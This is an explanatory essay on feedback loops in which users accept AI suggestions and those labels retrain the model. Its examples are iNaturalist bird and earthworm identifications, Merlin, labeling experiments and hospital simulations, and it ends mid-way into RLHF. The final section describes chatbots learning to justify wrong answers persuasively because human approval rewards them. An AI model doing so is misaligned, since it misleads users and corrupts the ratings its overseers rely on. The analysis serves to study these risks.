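| Developers export the data and train a new model | The photo counts as a House Wren | Someone corrects it before the export |

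### From a suggestion to Research Grade

When a user uploads photos, iNaturalist's image classifier, which the site calls computer vision, suggests a list of names. According to an older staff reply in *Don't use computer vision*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, the classifier uses only the first photo of each record, so a close-up of the wren's white eyebrow doesn't help if it comes second. Another model, the geomodel, predicts where each species lives, and the site uses it to mark some suggestions as expected nearby.

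Other users can agree with the observer's identification or propose a different one. The record becomes Research Grade when an identification has community support, normally at species level. *Using iNaturalist data for research* explains that, in practice, one person proposes a name and another agrees. The observer can be one of the two. iNaturalist has no reputation system, so a beginner's agreement counts as much as an ornithologist's.

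Errors are harder to find once a record is Research Grade. A user points out in *Snubbing iNat data* that iNaturalist's Identify page, where volunteers work through records quickly, skips Research Grade records. According to *Quality control checks?*, no panel of experts screens these records systematically, although some knowledgeable people review their favorite groups of organisms as a hobby.

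### What a second user's agreement is worth

Suppose each photo shows one of two similar species, and two people each name the right one 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently, they will both be right on about 64 percent of photos and both wrong on about 4 percent. When they agree, they will therefore be right about 94 percent of the time (64/68).

If the second person always confirms the first person's choice, they will agree on every photo, but only 80 percent of the names will be right. If the second person does this half the time and judges independently the other half, about 86 percent of the names they agree on will be right. The records they agree on will be Research Grade in every case, and the label won't show whether the second person judged independently.

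Two people can also make the same error without copying each other, because both may have used the same classifier. One participant in *Thoughts on identifications using primarily Computer Vision Model* objected that "Computer vision said this was X twice" is very different from two people reaching that conclusion.

iNaturalist puts a badge on names that users pick from the computer vision list, but the badge shows only that someone clicked. Several experienced users in the same thread said they often recognize the organism and click because it is faster than typing a scientific name. Someone else might rely on the suggestion but type the name, or take it from another app, and leave no badge.

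Researchers therefore can't calculate how often users accept wrong names from the share of badged names that are wrong. They would also need to know which wrong names users saw and rejected. Individual mistakes can be more revealing. A mushroom specialist in the thread had seen pinecones and acorns identified as morels, a mistake someone using a field guide would be unlikely to make.

### What goes into the next model

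iNaturalist adds a species to the model once it has around 100 photos and 60 observations, according to loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*, a post on the site's blog. Staff update the model every month or two. The version they released on January 7, 2026 covered 112,613 species and broader groups, and used data exported on November 16. Anyone who corrected the wren in December was too late for that version.

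An iNaturalist record does not have to be Research Grade to be used in training. *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a help page from November 2024, says only that records with a matching community identification get priority. Developers use at most five photos from a record, which limits the effect of any single misidentification. The photos they set aside for testing the model must have a community identification. If that identification is wrong, a model that repeats the error is scored as correct.

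A few wrong records make little difference to a common species but can matter a great deal to a rarely recorded one. In *How influential are incorrect Research Grade observations for CV learning?*, a user reports that as many as ten Research Grade records of one moth, *Tarache aprica*, showed *Tarache abdominalis*. *T. aprica* had nearly 1,300 Research Grade records, so the errors made up less than 1 percent. *T. abdominalis* was not yet in the model, and ten records are a sixth of the 60 it needed to be included.

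The model cannot suggest a species that falls short of the threshold, so photos of that species tend to get a lookalike's name. The user in *Snubbing iNat data* saw this happen to Chilean nailwort, a small plant that many people had recorded as sandcarpet. The model came to suggest sandcarpet first for photos of nailwort and did not suggest nailwort. The user corrected sandcarpet records in areas where nailwort grows and later noticed fewer mistakes, but did not count them.

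Moving a doubtful record back to its genus is often the most accurate correction, but it may teach the model very little. A participant in the thread *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it* explains that if any species in a genus qualifies for the model, developers train on photos of the qualifying species and ignore those identified only to genus. The thread began with the shed skins of cicadas, which are notoriously hard to identify. If specialists move some of them to a broader group, the model learns only from the skins that still have a species name, including any that are misidentified.

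This may also explain a case in *When the CV has confidently mis-learned a species*. Two American tussock moth species are easy to tell apart as caterpillars but impossible to tell apart in photos as adults. The model still identified the adults as one of the two species with over 99 percent certainty. It would learn to do this if nearly all the adults in its training photos were labeled as that species.

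Even a successful correction can take a long time to reach users' phones. iNaturalist (2026) updated the model that runs on phones from version 2.20 to 2.30 in July, although the website's model had reached 2.27 by January. In *iNaturalist's earthworm problem and how to fix it*, one user reports that people were still choosing one species from the app's suggestions in October, eight months after it was removed from the website's model. The delay in updating the phone model may explain this.

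### The loop that users described

A year after iNaturalist introduced computer vision, *ID Feedback Loop* (2018), written under the username Upupa epops, described how errors could spread on the site. In this account, someone finds a similar-looking picture online and uses the species name given with it. If nobody objects, they become confident enough to identify other people's records, and many of those observers agree without checking. More users then copy the name from the growing number of Research Grade records. Eventually the species has enough of these records for the model to suggest it, which leads to still more.

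People make the first errors in this version of the loop, and the model adds to them later. Removing a species from the model may therefore slow the errors without stopping them. The user who reported the eight-month delay also saw a steady flow of names from people who had learned the species on iNaturalist or elsewhere. These people may hold the kind of lasting wrong belief that P20 feared, but nobody has tested what they believe.

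The 2018 post gives examples but no error rate. One was a hoverfly, *Eupeodes americanus*, with almost 100 Research Grade records. When Upupa epops asked people how they had identified it, they usually said that the area had many other such records and that it looked similar. But Upupa epops also acknowledged that the problem might be smaller than it seemed. Another example was a group of blowflies, though many of those identifications may have been correct because the species are common.

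Users later compiled a list of the model's persistent errors, *Computer vision clean-up (archive)*. As a rough rule, a species belongs on it only if at least 100 records are currently wrong and volunteers can't keep up with new ones. The list has more than 200 entries, including daffodils, honeybees and cattle. It also gives common causes, such as a lack of experts, related species missing from the model, and common names so broad that they seem to cover every similar organism.

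None of the entries is a bird. Birds have many experienced identifiers, and their field marks often show in photos, so a misidentified wren is probably more likely to be corrected than a misidentified worm.

### Cleaning up the earthworms

The most detailed case involves the common earthworm, *Lumbricus terrestris*. In *iNaturalist's earthworm problem and how to fix it*, the user thirty_legs describes reviewing all of the species' roughly 4,000 Research Grade records in 2025 and finding that only a little over half were correct. The model was suggesting this species for nearly every earthworm, including some that looked nothing like it.

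thirty_legs then kept a tally of records whose observers had picked a name from the computer vision list. It covers the model in use before October 2025 and the one that replaced it that month:

| | Before the October model | With the October model |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 1,624 | 1,622 |
| Species names that were correct | 47 of 757 (6%) | 99 of 748 (13%) |
| Broader names that were correct | 480 of 849 (57%) | 511 of 858 (60%) |
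| Worms wrongly named *L. terrestris* | 440 | 279 |

Wrong uses of the name fell by more than a third, as expected if the cleanup had worked. But many of the errors moved to another species, *Aporrectodea caliginosa*, and most species names were still wrong. The tally also had no comparison group and relied on the judgment of one person, who seems to have counted a name as incorrect if the photo was too poor to support it.

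Another user objected that the figures show what observers chose, not what the model recommended. Observers of bees, for example, often pick a wrong name when the right one is also on the list. thirty_legs accepted the point. Some of the errors may therefore come from users' choices, which retraining the model would not necessarily change.

Other cleanups have removed a species from the model altogether, but they took great effort. One person moved about 10,000 millipede records to a broader group before the model dropped the species. Adding species to the model can also reduce errors. The model used to identify nearly every peat moss as *Sphagnum squarrosum*, but largely stopped after volunteers identified enough photos of other peat mosses for it to recognize them.

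### When the reason comes from the same records

iNaturalist doesn't give a written reason for its suggestions, but a label such as "expected nearby" also works as an explanation. Earlier misidentifications can make it wrong. After the cleanup, thirty_legs found that the common earthworm was still "expected nearby" in equatorial places where it has never lived.

A participant in *Don't use computer vision* describes the same problem with school projects. If one class leaves misidentified plants on the site, the next semester's students may see those species marked as seen nearby and conclude that they grow on campus. The label, which comes from the earlier misidentifications, makes the wrong name more convincing.

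The geomodel can also help catch errors. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* describes using it to find records outside a species' predicted range, though the model also flagged cave salamanders from a well-documented introduced population in Germany. But if wrong records have already enlarged the predicted range, the geomodel will not flag the next wrong record from the same place.

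### How accurate the records are overall

People write forum posts about the worst groups, so these cases can't show how common errors are. For an overall figure, iNaturalist (2024) drew a random sample of 10,000 records, and more than 2,750 volunteers with experience in the relevant groups identified them again. They found that 95 percent of the Research Grade records were correct. *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (iNaturalist, 2024) reports the same figure for the next round.

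In December 2025, a fifth round of the experiment found 91 percent of records correct, 8 percent uncertain and 1 percent incorrect. According to iNaturalist's blog, qualified volunteers had not reviewed the uncertain records in time, and many were almost certainly correct. But under the experiment's scoring rules, a record was also uncertain if volunteers disagreed or could confirm only a broader group. Errors are probably more common among those records. Accuracy could be from 91 to 99 percent, depending on how many of the uncertain records are correct.

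Records of some groups are much less accurate than average. In the 2024 round, 81 percent of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a margin of error from 68 to 91 percent. For rare North American insects, the estimate from all rounds is 76 percent, based on only 74 records. Smaller groups hardly affect the average. If one record in 1,000 were of an earthworm and half of those were wrong, the errors would lower the average by 0.05 percentage points.

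The average is also a poor guide to the training data. According to an older staff note in *Don't use computer vision*, developers randomly chose at most 1,000 photos of each species. Under such a limit, mallards supply no more training photos than a much rarer duck with 1,000 photos, although they may make up a far larger share of the records. Training can also include records that are not Research Grade. For both reasons, the share of wrong labels in the training data is probably higher than the experiments suggest.

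The method may also miss errors that many users share. The experiments assume that the volunteers are right. A volunteer qualifies for a group after being the first to suggest at least three names in it that others later agreed with, so someone could qualify with wrong names if others agreed with them. One participant in the 2024 round received a record from a genus they had identified only in three of their own photos, using computer vision suggestions they couldn't verify. iNaturalist told volunteers to give a broader name when they were unsure, which should limit the damage if they follow it.

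### Merlin's identifications in eBird

eBird relies on volunteer reviewers, who ask for evidence when someone reports an unusual bird. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* interviewed one of them, Tim Carney, who covers several counties in Maryland. In a typical migration season, he might have to email users about as many as 50 reports. His workload then grew dramatically, which he attributes to birders relying on Sound ID, Merlin's feature for identifying birds by ear.

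Many of the reports concern the Philadelphia Vireo, whose song is extremely similar to that of the more common Red-eyed Vireo. Sound ID analyzes three seconds at a time, but telling the two apart can require listening to the rhythm of a longer passage. However, more reports don't necessarily mean more errors. Drew Weber, Merlin's project manager, thinks birders used to overlook Philadelphia Vireos and that the app is helping to correct this. When Audubon published the article, the Cornell Lab was still investigating how Merlin affected eBird's data.

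Some of these identifications can reach Merlin's training data. The Cornell Lab asks users who report a bird based on Sound ID to attach the recording. Audubon says in its article that these recordings give reviewers evidence and help train Merlin, but does not say whether a reviewer has to approve the name first. A report without a recording or photo cannot become a training example, but it could still influence Merlin's photo identifications, because those draw on local sighting records.

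Reviewers are most likely to notice a species that isn't expected in the area. One Merlin user reported a Plush-crested Jay, a South American species, in a Michigan backyard, and other birders soon pointed out the mistake on social media. A Marsh Wren reported as a House Wren would attract much less attention in a county where both are common, but the photo would be just as mislabeled as a training example.

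### Expert review

British earthworm records go through a stricter check. Research Grade records pass from iNaturalist to iRecord, a British recording platform, where the volunteer who runs the National Earthworm Recording Scheme checks them and gives each a verification status, so agreement between two users who clicked on the same suggestion isn't enough to verify a record.

This kind of review makes the remaining species names more reliable, but it also removes some correct ones, as mistrustful users do when they reject correct identifications. On iNaturalist, according to thirty_legs, the same expert moves all but exceptionally good earthworm photos back to the family level, including some that thirty_legs would confidently identify more precisely.

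The expert's decision in iRecord protects the British records, but iNaturalist's model learns from the names on iNaturalist, so someone has to correct those too. He has therefore started monthly sessions at the Natural History Museum in London, where volunteers photograph live worms, preserve them and examine them under a microscope. At least two people identify each worm before adding its name to iNaturalist. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than two users clicking on a suggested name, because they have seen features that the photo doesn't show.

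Experts can't check every record. BeeWatch's experts had fewer than 3,000 bumblebee records a year to check, but thirty_legs had about 150,000 earthworm records and almost no help, and sometimes hundreds more needed correction in a single day.

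## What happens when a model is retrained on labels it suggested

A record that nobody has time to check keeps the name users gave it. If users took that name from the model's suggestion, the next model is trained partly on the previous model's answers. The harm depends on how much suggestions change the labels people give, and on how much of that change the next model learns.

### How much suggestions change labels

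Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the change in labels directly. They showed 410 online workers quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston and asked which themes from a list, such as mistrust of vaccines or the cost of housing, applied to each quote. Some workers saw only the quote, while others also saw the themes a language model had picked. Five people worked on each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

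For the New York quotes, workers without suggestions chose 40 percent of the themes that OpenAI's GPT-4 had picked. Workers who saw GPT-4's picks chose 81 to 87 percent of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share of GPT-4's themes that workers chose unanimously also rose, from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. Someone who saw only the finished labels would probably take this agreement as a sign of quality, although it arose because five people had read the same suggestion. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

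The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same in both cases. On one theme, health education and support, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

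The higher scores don't prove that the labels got worse, because identifying themes takes judgment and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that the workers had overlooked. Unlike a theme, a bird's species is a matter of fact, and an experienced birder would probably accept fewer suggestions than an online worker doing an unfamiliar task.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They wrote figures containing planted errors, presented them as an AI's readings of tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, and asked 2,784 people to check them. People caught 82 percent of wrong digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 percent of errors that broke a rule about which figures count, although every screen listed the rules.

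A user has to know what to look for to notice that an app has confused two species of wren, which makes the mistake more like a broken rule than a mistyped digit. Users are therefore likely to catch an app's absurd errors and accept its subtle ones, so most of the errors that reach the training data are subtle.

Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants accepted more of the AI's errors, perhaps to save themselves the work. But they also marked fewer correct figures as wrong, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others). A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who were skeptical of AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall.

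### A simple model of the loop

A small formula can show how users' acceptance turns into errors in later models. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are hypothetical. It uses six quantities:

- e is the model's error rate, the share of photos it misidentifies.
- s is the share of labels that people give after seeing the model's suggestion.
- a is the acceptance rate, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept.
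- b is the error rate of the other labels, which people give without seeing a suggestion.
- m is the error due to hard images, such as blurred photos, which would remain even if every label were right.
- g is how strongly label errors pass into the next model. If g is 1, wrong labels on 7 percent of the training photos add 7 percentage points to the next model's error rate. If g is 0, they add nothing.

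Suppose a model misidentifies 10 percent of photos, and people give 1,000 new labels, 800 of them after seeing its suggestion. The model is wrong on 80 of those 800 photos. If people accept 80 percent of its wrong names, they add 64 wrong labels. If 5 percent of the other 200 labels are also wrong, that adds 10 more, so 74 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, or 7.4 percent. With g at 1 and hard images adding 5 points, the next model's error rate is 12.4 percent.

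In symbols:

next e = m + g(1 − s)b + g·s·a·e

The last term makes this a loop, because the old error rate helps to determine the new one. If developers keep retraining, the error rate approaches a level at which each new model is as good as the last. Setting "next e" equal to e and solving gives this steady state:

steady e = [m + g(1 − s)b] ÷ (1 − g·s·a)

This works only if g·s·a is below 1. If people labeled every photo after seeing a suggestion and accepted every wrong name, and g were 1, each model would repeat all of the last one's errors and add new ones. The error rate would rise by m with every retraining until the formula no longer applied.

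The table below shows how the steady error rate depends on the acceptance rate when m and b are 5 percent, s is 80 percent and g is 1. The last column gives the error rate developers would measure if they tested the model on labels users had confirmed.

| Acceptance rate | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 25.0% | 1.3% |

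The true error rate grows faster as acceptance rises. Raising acceptance from 30 to 50 percent adds about 2 percentage points to the error rate, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent adds more than 8.

Suggestions can also make the data better. This happens when people accept fewer errors from the model than they would make themselves, which in the formula means that a·e is smaller than b. If people labeled every photo without suggestions, the error rate would be 10 percent (m plus b), the same as with suggestions and an acceptance rate of 50 percent. With suggestions and an acceptance rate of 30 percent, it is lower. P19, the Merlin user who described both versions of the loop, was therefore right that it could make the data better or worse.

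An increase in acceptance from 50 to 80 percent is large. In the bee experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues, the biggest increase with similar photos was from 47.3 to 69.1 percent, which would raise the steady error rate from 9.7 to 13.4 percent. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance from 60.0 to 62.3 percent, which would add about half a point to the steady error rate.

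### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people accept every correct suggestion and that anyone who rejects a wrong one enters the correct name. But a birder who rightly rejects "House Wren" may enter "Sedge Wren" when that is wrong too. If a fifth of those who reject a wrong name enter another wrong one, the steady error rate rises from 16.7 to 18.3 percent when people accept 80 percent of wrong suggestions.

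It also assumes that developers train each model only on labels collected using the previous one. Most keep their older photos, which slows the rise in errors. The error rate still reaches the same level if new labels eventually far outnumber the old ones, but that could take many years.

The formula also treats m as fixed, although classifiers usually improve with more photos. A growing platform's models could therefore get better every year despite the loop, but more slowly than they would without it, which is much harder to notice than a decline.

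Finally, the formula uses one acceptance rate for every kind of error. In the emissions experiment, people accepted 18 percent of wrong digits but 69 percent of errors that broke a rule. With the other quantities unchanged, those rates give steady error rates of 7.0 and 13.4 percent. The formula is therefore more useful for one pair of similar species than for a whole app.

### How a worse model can get a better score

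In the table, the apparent error rate falls as the true error rate rises. A test on user-confirmed labels counts a wrong name as an error only if the user rejected it, so the apparent error rate is e(1 − a).

Suppose developers add a persuasive explanation to an app, and the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. The error rates then change as follows:

| Stage | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
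|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| With the explanation, same model | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| After 1 retraining | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| After 3 retrainings | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| After 5 retrainings | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Steady state | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The score improves sharply before anyone has retrained the model, because users accept more of the errors the model was already making. It then gets slightly worse with each retraining but never returns to its old level. Developers who compared the app before and after the change would conclude that the explanation had helped.

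A test set that also contains labels from people who saw no suggestion gives a more accurate error rate, but it can still hide a decline in the model. If those labels make up 20 percent of the set and their errors are independent of the model's, the apparent error rate is 6.8 percent at 50 percent acceptance and 6.7 percent at 80 percent, even though the true error rate is two-thirds higher at 80 percent.

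GPT-4's higher score in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows the same effect with real people. Using a second model as a judge may not solve the problem. Llama, a language model from Meta, scored 0.62 when the researchers graded it against GPT-4's labels, but 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked alone. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so they probably shared some errors.

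### What iNaturalist's comparison tested

iNaturalist's staff have looked into why their model's accuracy changes from month to month. One possible cause is the limit of 1,000 training photos per species, which means that each month's model learns common species from a different selection. According to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, a staff post from March 2024, they trained two versions of one model on the same species but different selections of photos. They then tested both on 1,000 Research Grade records from each major group of organisms or region. The two versions differed by less than about 2 percentage points.

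This test showed how much the chance selection of photos affected the results. It could not have detected a feedback loop, because both selections came from the same pool of records. If users had added many records to that pool under a wrong name suggested by an earlier model, both versions would have learned it. The staff also counted a version as right when it agreed with the community's identification, so the test measured apparent error.

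The result still shows how much scores vary by chance. In the example above, the apparent error rate falls by 1.7 points between the two steady states, which is within the variation that iNaturalist found. The staff also concluded that average accuracy was holding steady while they added about 1,000 species and other groups a month. That may well be true, since most Research Grade records are correct, but the test would give much the same result if a loop were raising the true error rate for some species.

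Staff could check for a feedback loop by training two versions of the model, one on all records and the other only on records whose names nobody had picked from the model's list, with the same number of photos of each species in both sets. They would then test both versions on photos that specialists had identified without seeing a suggestion. If the version trained on all records repeated the old model's errors more often, the suggestions would be the likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because some people type a name they first saw in the list.

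### Random and systematic errors

The value of g depends mostly on whether label errors follow a pattern. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photos of Marsh Wrens, and people have labeled 100 of them "House Wren". If those 100 are random, about 90 percent of the photos of each kind still have the right name. A classifier that learns the most common name for each kind of photo will ignore the errors, so g is close to 0.

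Now suppose the 100 errors are all in photos where the white eyebrow is in shadow, and there are only 110 such photos. The classifier will learn that a wren with a shadowed eyebrow is a House Wren. The overall share of wrong labels is the same, but g is close to 1 for these photos.

Errors that people accept from a model tend to be systematic, because a model makes the same mistake on similar photos. People's own errors vary more, though they can also follow a pattern. If all the label errors in the example were nearly random, with g at 0.2, raising acceptance from 50 to 80 percent would increase the steady error rate only from 5.7 to 6.0 percent.

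A simulation from particle physics shows that a feedback loop can be harmless when people's errors are random. In *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*, Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues (2024) trained an algorithm to recognize when a detector was malfunctioning. Simulated workers supplied the labels and got a random 30 percent of them wrong. The algorithm became more accurate than the workers, even when they could see its answer and sometimes adopted it, which they did more often when its confidence seemed high.

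In this case, following the algorithm helped because its answers were better than the workers' own. But the simulated workers had no shared misconceptions, which Jullian Parra and colleagues expect to be the main difficulty with real workers. A group of birders might all believe, for example, that House Wrens have a white eyebrow. Parra and colleagues suggest that experts regularly inspect examples of what the workers consider normal.

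More votes don't remove a shared error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if three people judge independently, each with probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.8, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If p is 0.4, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than one person's 40 percent.

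In an experiment by Epping and colleagues, students looked for cancerous white blood cells in images. When only 10 percent of the images showed one, individual students missed 51 percent of them, and larger groups missed more. On iNaturalist, if most users accept the wrong name for a certain kind of photo, extra votes from similar users will only make that name look more secure.

### When loops stay stable

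The condition that g·s·a must be below 1 has a close relative in published theory. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that developers retrain on a mixture of people's labels and the previous model's own labels. They tracked a model's bias, such as how often it labels the person in a photo as a woman compared with how often people do. Suppose that in each round people label h new examples and the model labels k, and that one round of training adds at most δ (delta) to the bias in the data. They proved that the total increase then never exceeds:

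δ × (h + k) ÷ h

The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80 percent. The bias stays within this limit no matter how many times developers retrain the model, as long as people keep contributing their own labels and δ doesn't grow with the dataset.

The illustrative formula gives the same multiplier when users accept every suggestion and g is 1, which is the case that matches theirs. The steady error rate is then b + m/(1 − s), and 1/(1 − s) equals (h + k)/h. Real users reject some wrong names, which makes the multiplier smaller.

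Taori and Hashimoto also ran the loop with real models. In one experiment, a classifier sorted small images into ten categories, and half the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier labeled 80 percent of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half. Its accuracy improved over the same period because the dataset had grown tenfold.

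In another experiment, the model described what people in photos were doing. About 70 percent of the people shown in activities such as cooking were women, but the first model labeled them as women 90 percent of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97 percent when the model had labeled 80 percent of the new photos, and to 95 percent when it had labeled half. The theory did not guarantee stability here because δ was large from the start.

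Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference by how a model labels ambiguous inputs. Suppose each photo in a set could show a House Wren or a Marsh Wren, and two-thirds of the birds are House Wrens. A model that always gives the likelier name will label them all House Wren, and if users accept this, the next dataset will have no such photos labeled Marsh Wren. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the photos House Wren and the rest Marsh Wren keeps the proportions right, so the bias doesn't grow.

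Random naming would be a poor feature in a bird app. It would be right for only 56 percent of these photos, compared with 67 percent for always answering "House Wren". It would also give different users different names for similar birds. Naming only the wren family would avoid both problems. An app that gives more specific names can be overconfident, as iNaturalist's model is when it names adult tussock moths.

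### Loops in hospital data

Researchers have studied the harmful version of the loop most closely in medicine. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated it using about 31,000 intensive care records and a model that predicted which patients would die. In the simulation, a wrong prediction of death could lead doctors to give a patient only palliative care, and the patient then died. The next model learned from that death as if the prediction had been right.

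When the simulated doctors always trusted the model, its false alarms increased with each update, and the researchers found no sign of a limit. When the doctors followed it only some of the time, false alarms increased more slowly, as the formula predicts for a lower acceptance rate. Later in the simulation, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one updated each year with the affected records.

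In one test, the share of survivors whom the model flagged kept rising, but AUC, a standard score, stayed steady. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk, regardless of the level of risk at which it raises an alarm, so it did not reflect the damage.

In 2022 the same team published *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues). It mostly assumes the worst case, where every false alarm becomes a label. One experiment, however, compared two models that initially added about the same number of errors to the data. The first raised false alarms for 20 percent of survivors, and half of these became labels. The second raised them for 10 percent, and all became labels. The first model deteriorated less.

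The illustrative formula doesn't capture this, because halving the error rate gives the same result for one round as halving the acceptance rate. The distinction between random and systematic errors may explain the difference. If people catch a random half of a model's errors, the next model trains on both right and wrong labels for similar cases, whereas if they catch none, it trains only on wrong ones. Users who reject a wrong name now and then may therefore help more than one would expect from the number of their corrections.

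When a false alarm causes a death in the hospital simulations, the recorded death is real, so nobody can learn from the record later what would have happened with treatment. Errors in bird identification can still be corrected, because a birder who sees a photo of a misidentified Marsh Wren ten years later can fix the name.

### When people change too

The illustrative formula also treats b, the error rate of labels given without a suggestion, as fixed. But people who use an AI may later make the same errors without it, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgments more biased. The effect was larger than when they interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute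 the difference partly to AI's tendency to amplify biases in its data and partly to how people perceive AI.

If the same happened with birds, the labels that should limit the feedback loop would become less reliable. If people repeated, hypothetically, 30 percent of the model's errors when naming birds without it, on top of their usual errors, the steady error rate at 80 percent acceptance would rise from 16.7 to 20 percent. Developers would probably not notice, because these labels would appear to come from independent observers. Glickman and Sharot studied people's judgments, however, not the retraining of an identification app.

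### Safeguards in the data

Each quantity in the formula suggests a way to weaken the loop. The table starts from the case with 80 percent acceptance and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Steady error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Developers count each suggested label as half a label | 14.3% |
| People give half of all labels before seeing a suggestion, up from a fifth | 12.5% |
| Developers leave out all labels given after a suggestion | 10.0% |
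| Reviewers correct half of the errors that users accepted | 8.8% |

Review has the largest effect here, but experts' time is scarce, and the other changes need less of it.

**Asking before suggesting.** An app can ask for the user's own answer before it shows the model's. It has to store that first answer, because people who decide first can still be swayed afterwards, as the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. In 2022, Adam and colleagues proposed something similar for hospitals, where doctors would record their opinion before and after seeing the prediction for a random sample of patients. Comparing the two opinions would reveal how much the model influences them, and using only a sample would limit the extra work.

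With the numbers used here, this helps only if labels given without a suggestion are wrong less than 20 percent of the time. Beginners in the experiment by Morrison and colleagues were wrong on more than 90 percent of birds before they saw any advice, so asking them first would add worse errors to the data, unless the app let them answer "I don't know". An app would do better to ask users who have already shown that they can tell the species apart.

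Developers can give suggested labels less weight in training, or exclude them, only if the database records which labels were suggested. A useful record would include the model's version, the names it displayed, any explanation, and whether the user had already entered a name. It would also let developers calculate how often users accept suggestions, which iNaturalist's badge for suggested names does not. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the output of a translation system because they worried that the system would be trained on its own translations.

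Leaving out suspect labels worked well in a 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues. Discarding every new case that the model had flagged as a likely death, rightly or wrongly, worked better than discarding cases at random or those with the least confident predictions. A bird app could do the equivalent by discarding every photo whose label matches the model's suggestion, but that would also remove most of the correct labels, and it might leave too few photos of a rare species to train on.

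Without such a record, it is difficult to find the errors afterwards. In 2022, Adam and colleagues tested three methods for detecting wrong labels. In a dataset on incomes, all three were worse at detecting errors created by the loop than random ones, and in a dataset on credit risk, none did better than chance. Similar software tends to accept a model's errors as correct for much the same reason that the model made them.

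Developers can measure the true error rate with an independent test set of photos that qualified people have identified without seeing the model's answers. This reveals the loop but doesn't weaken it. A few hundred photos can be enough. With 500, chance would usually move the measured error rate by no more than about 3 percentage points, so developers could tell a rate of 10 percent from one of 16.7 percent. The photos should include difficult pairs of species, because an average over common birds could hide the problem. For earthworms, specimens that people have examined under a microscope would make a better test than photos alone.

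Developers can also look for warning signs in ordinary data. In their 2020 paper, Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether labels agree with the model more often after its release than before. A sudden increase after an app adds explanations would be suspicious but wouldn't prove a problem, because agreement also rises when explanations help users recognize right answers.

**Keeping older labels and limiting what the model memorizes.** In the 2022 simulations, frequent updates did little extra harm if developers kept all their earlier data, but much more if they discarded the oldest data each time. Labels from before an app made suggestions are therefore worth keeping. Simpler models also deteriorated less than large ones, and standard training techniques that discourage memorizing individual examples reduced the deterioration too. In the formula, these techniques lower g. They may be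 harder to apply to birds, because a model that ignores unusual examples might also ignore the few photos of a rare species.

Some people are much better than others at rejecting wrong names, so a platform can give their votes more weight, as the plant identification app Pl@ntNet does. According to *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024), users with enough weight can later overturn a name that others have established. The researchers compared this system with simpler ones, including a two-thirds vote, on plants from southwestern Europe. They treated identifications by 98 botanical experts as correct.

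Suppose two beginners agree on "House Wren" and each has a weight of 1. Under a simple vote, two experienced birders who disagreed could only produce a tie. If an experienced birder has a weight of 5, one is enough to change the name. But many plant records have very few votes, and weighting can't correct a name that no expert has looked at. The weights also need a basis other than agreement among users, because otherwise users who accepted the model's popular errors would gain influence by agreeing with each other.

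Researchers have rarely tested safeguards like these over many rounds of retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy through repeated retraining or with live users. Of these, 22 concerned recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or music, partly because the search targeted them. The review also cites simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after further retraining, so one successful update would not show that a safeguard works.

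## When users' approval is the training signal

When a user accepts "House Wren" for a photo of a Marsh Wren, the photo may get the wrong label, but nobody trains the app to justify the name more persuasively. Chatbot developers can unintentionally train their chatbots to justify wrong answers more persuasively. They ask people to rate whole responses, which often contain both an answer and an explanation, and train the chatbot to write responses that people would rate highly. If people rate a wrong answer highly because its explanation is persuasive, the training rewards both the answer and the explanation.

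The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose someone shows a chatbot the Marsh Wren and asks what it is:

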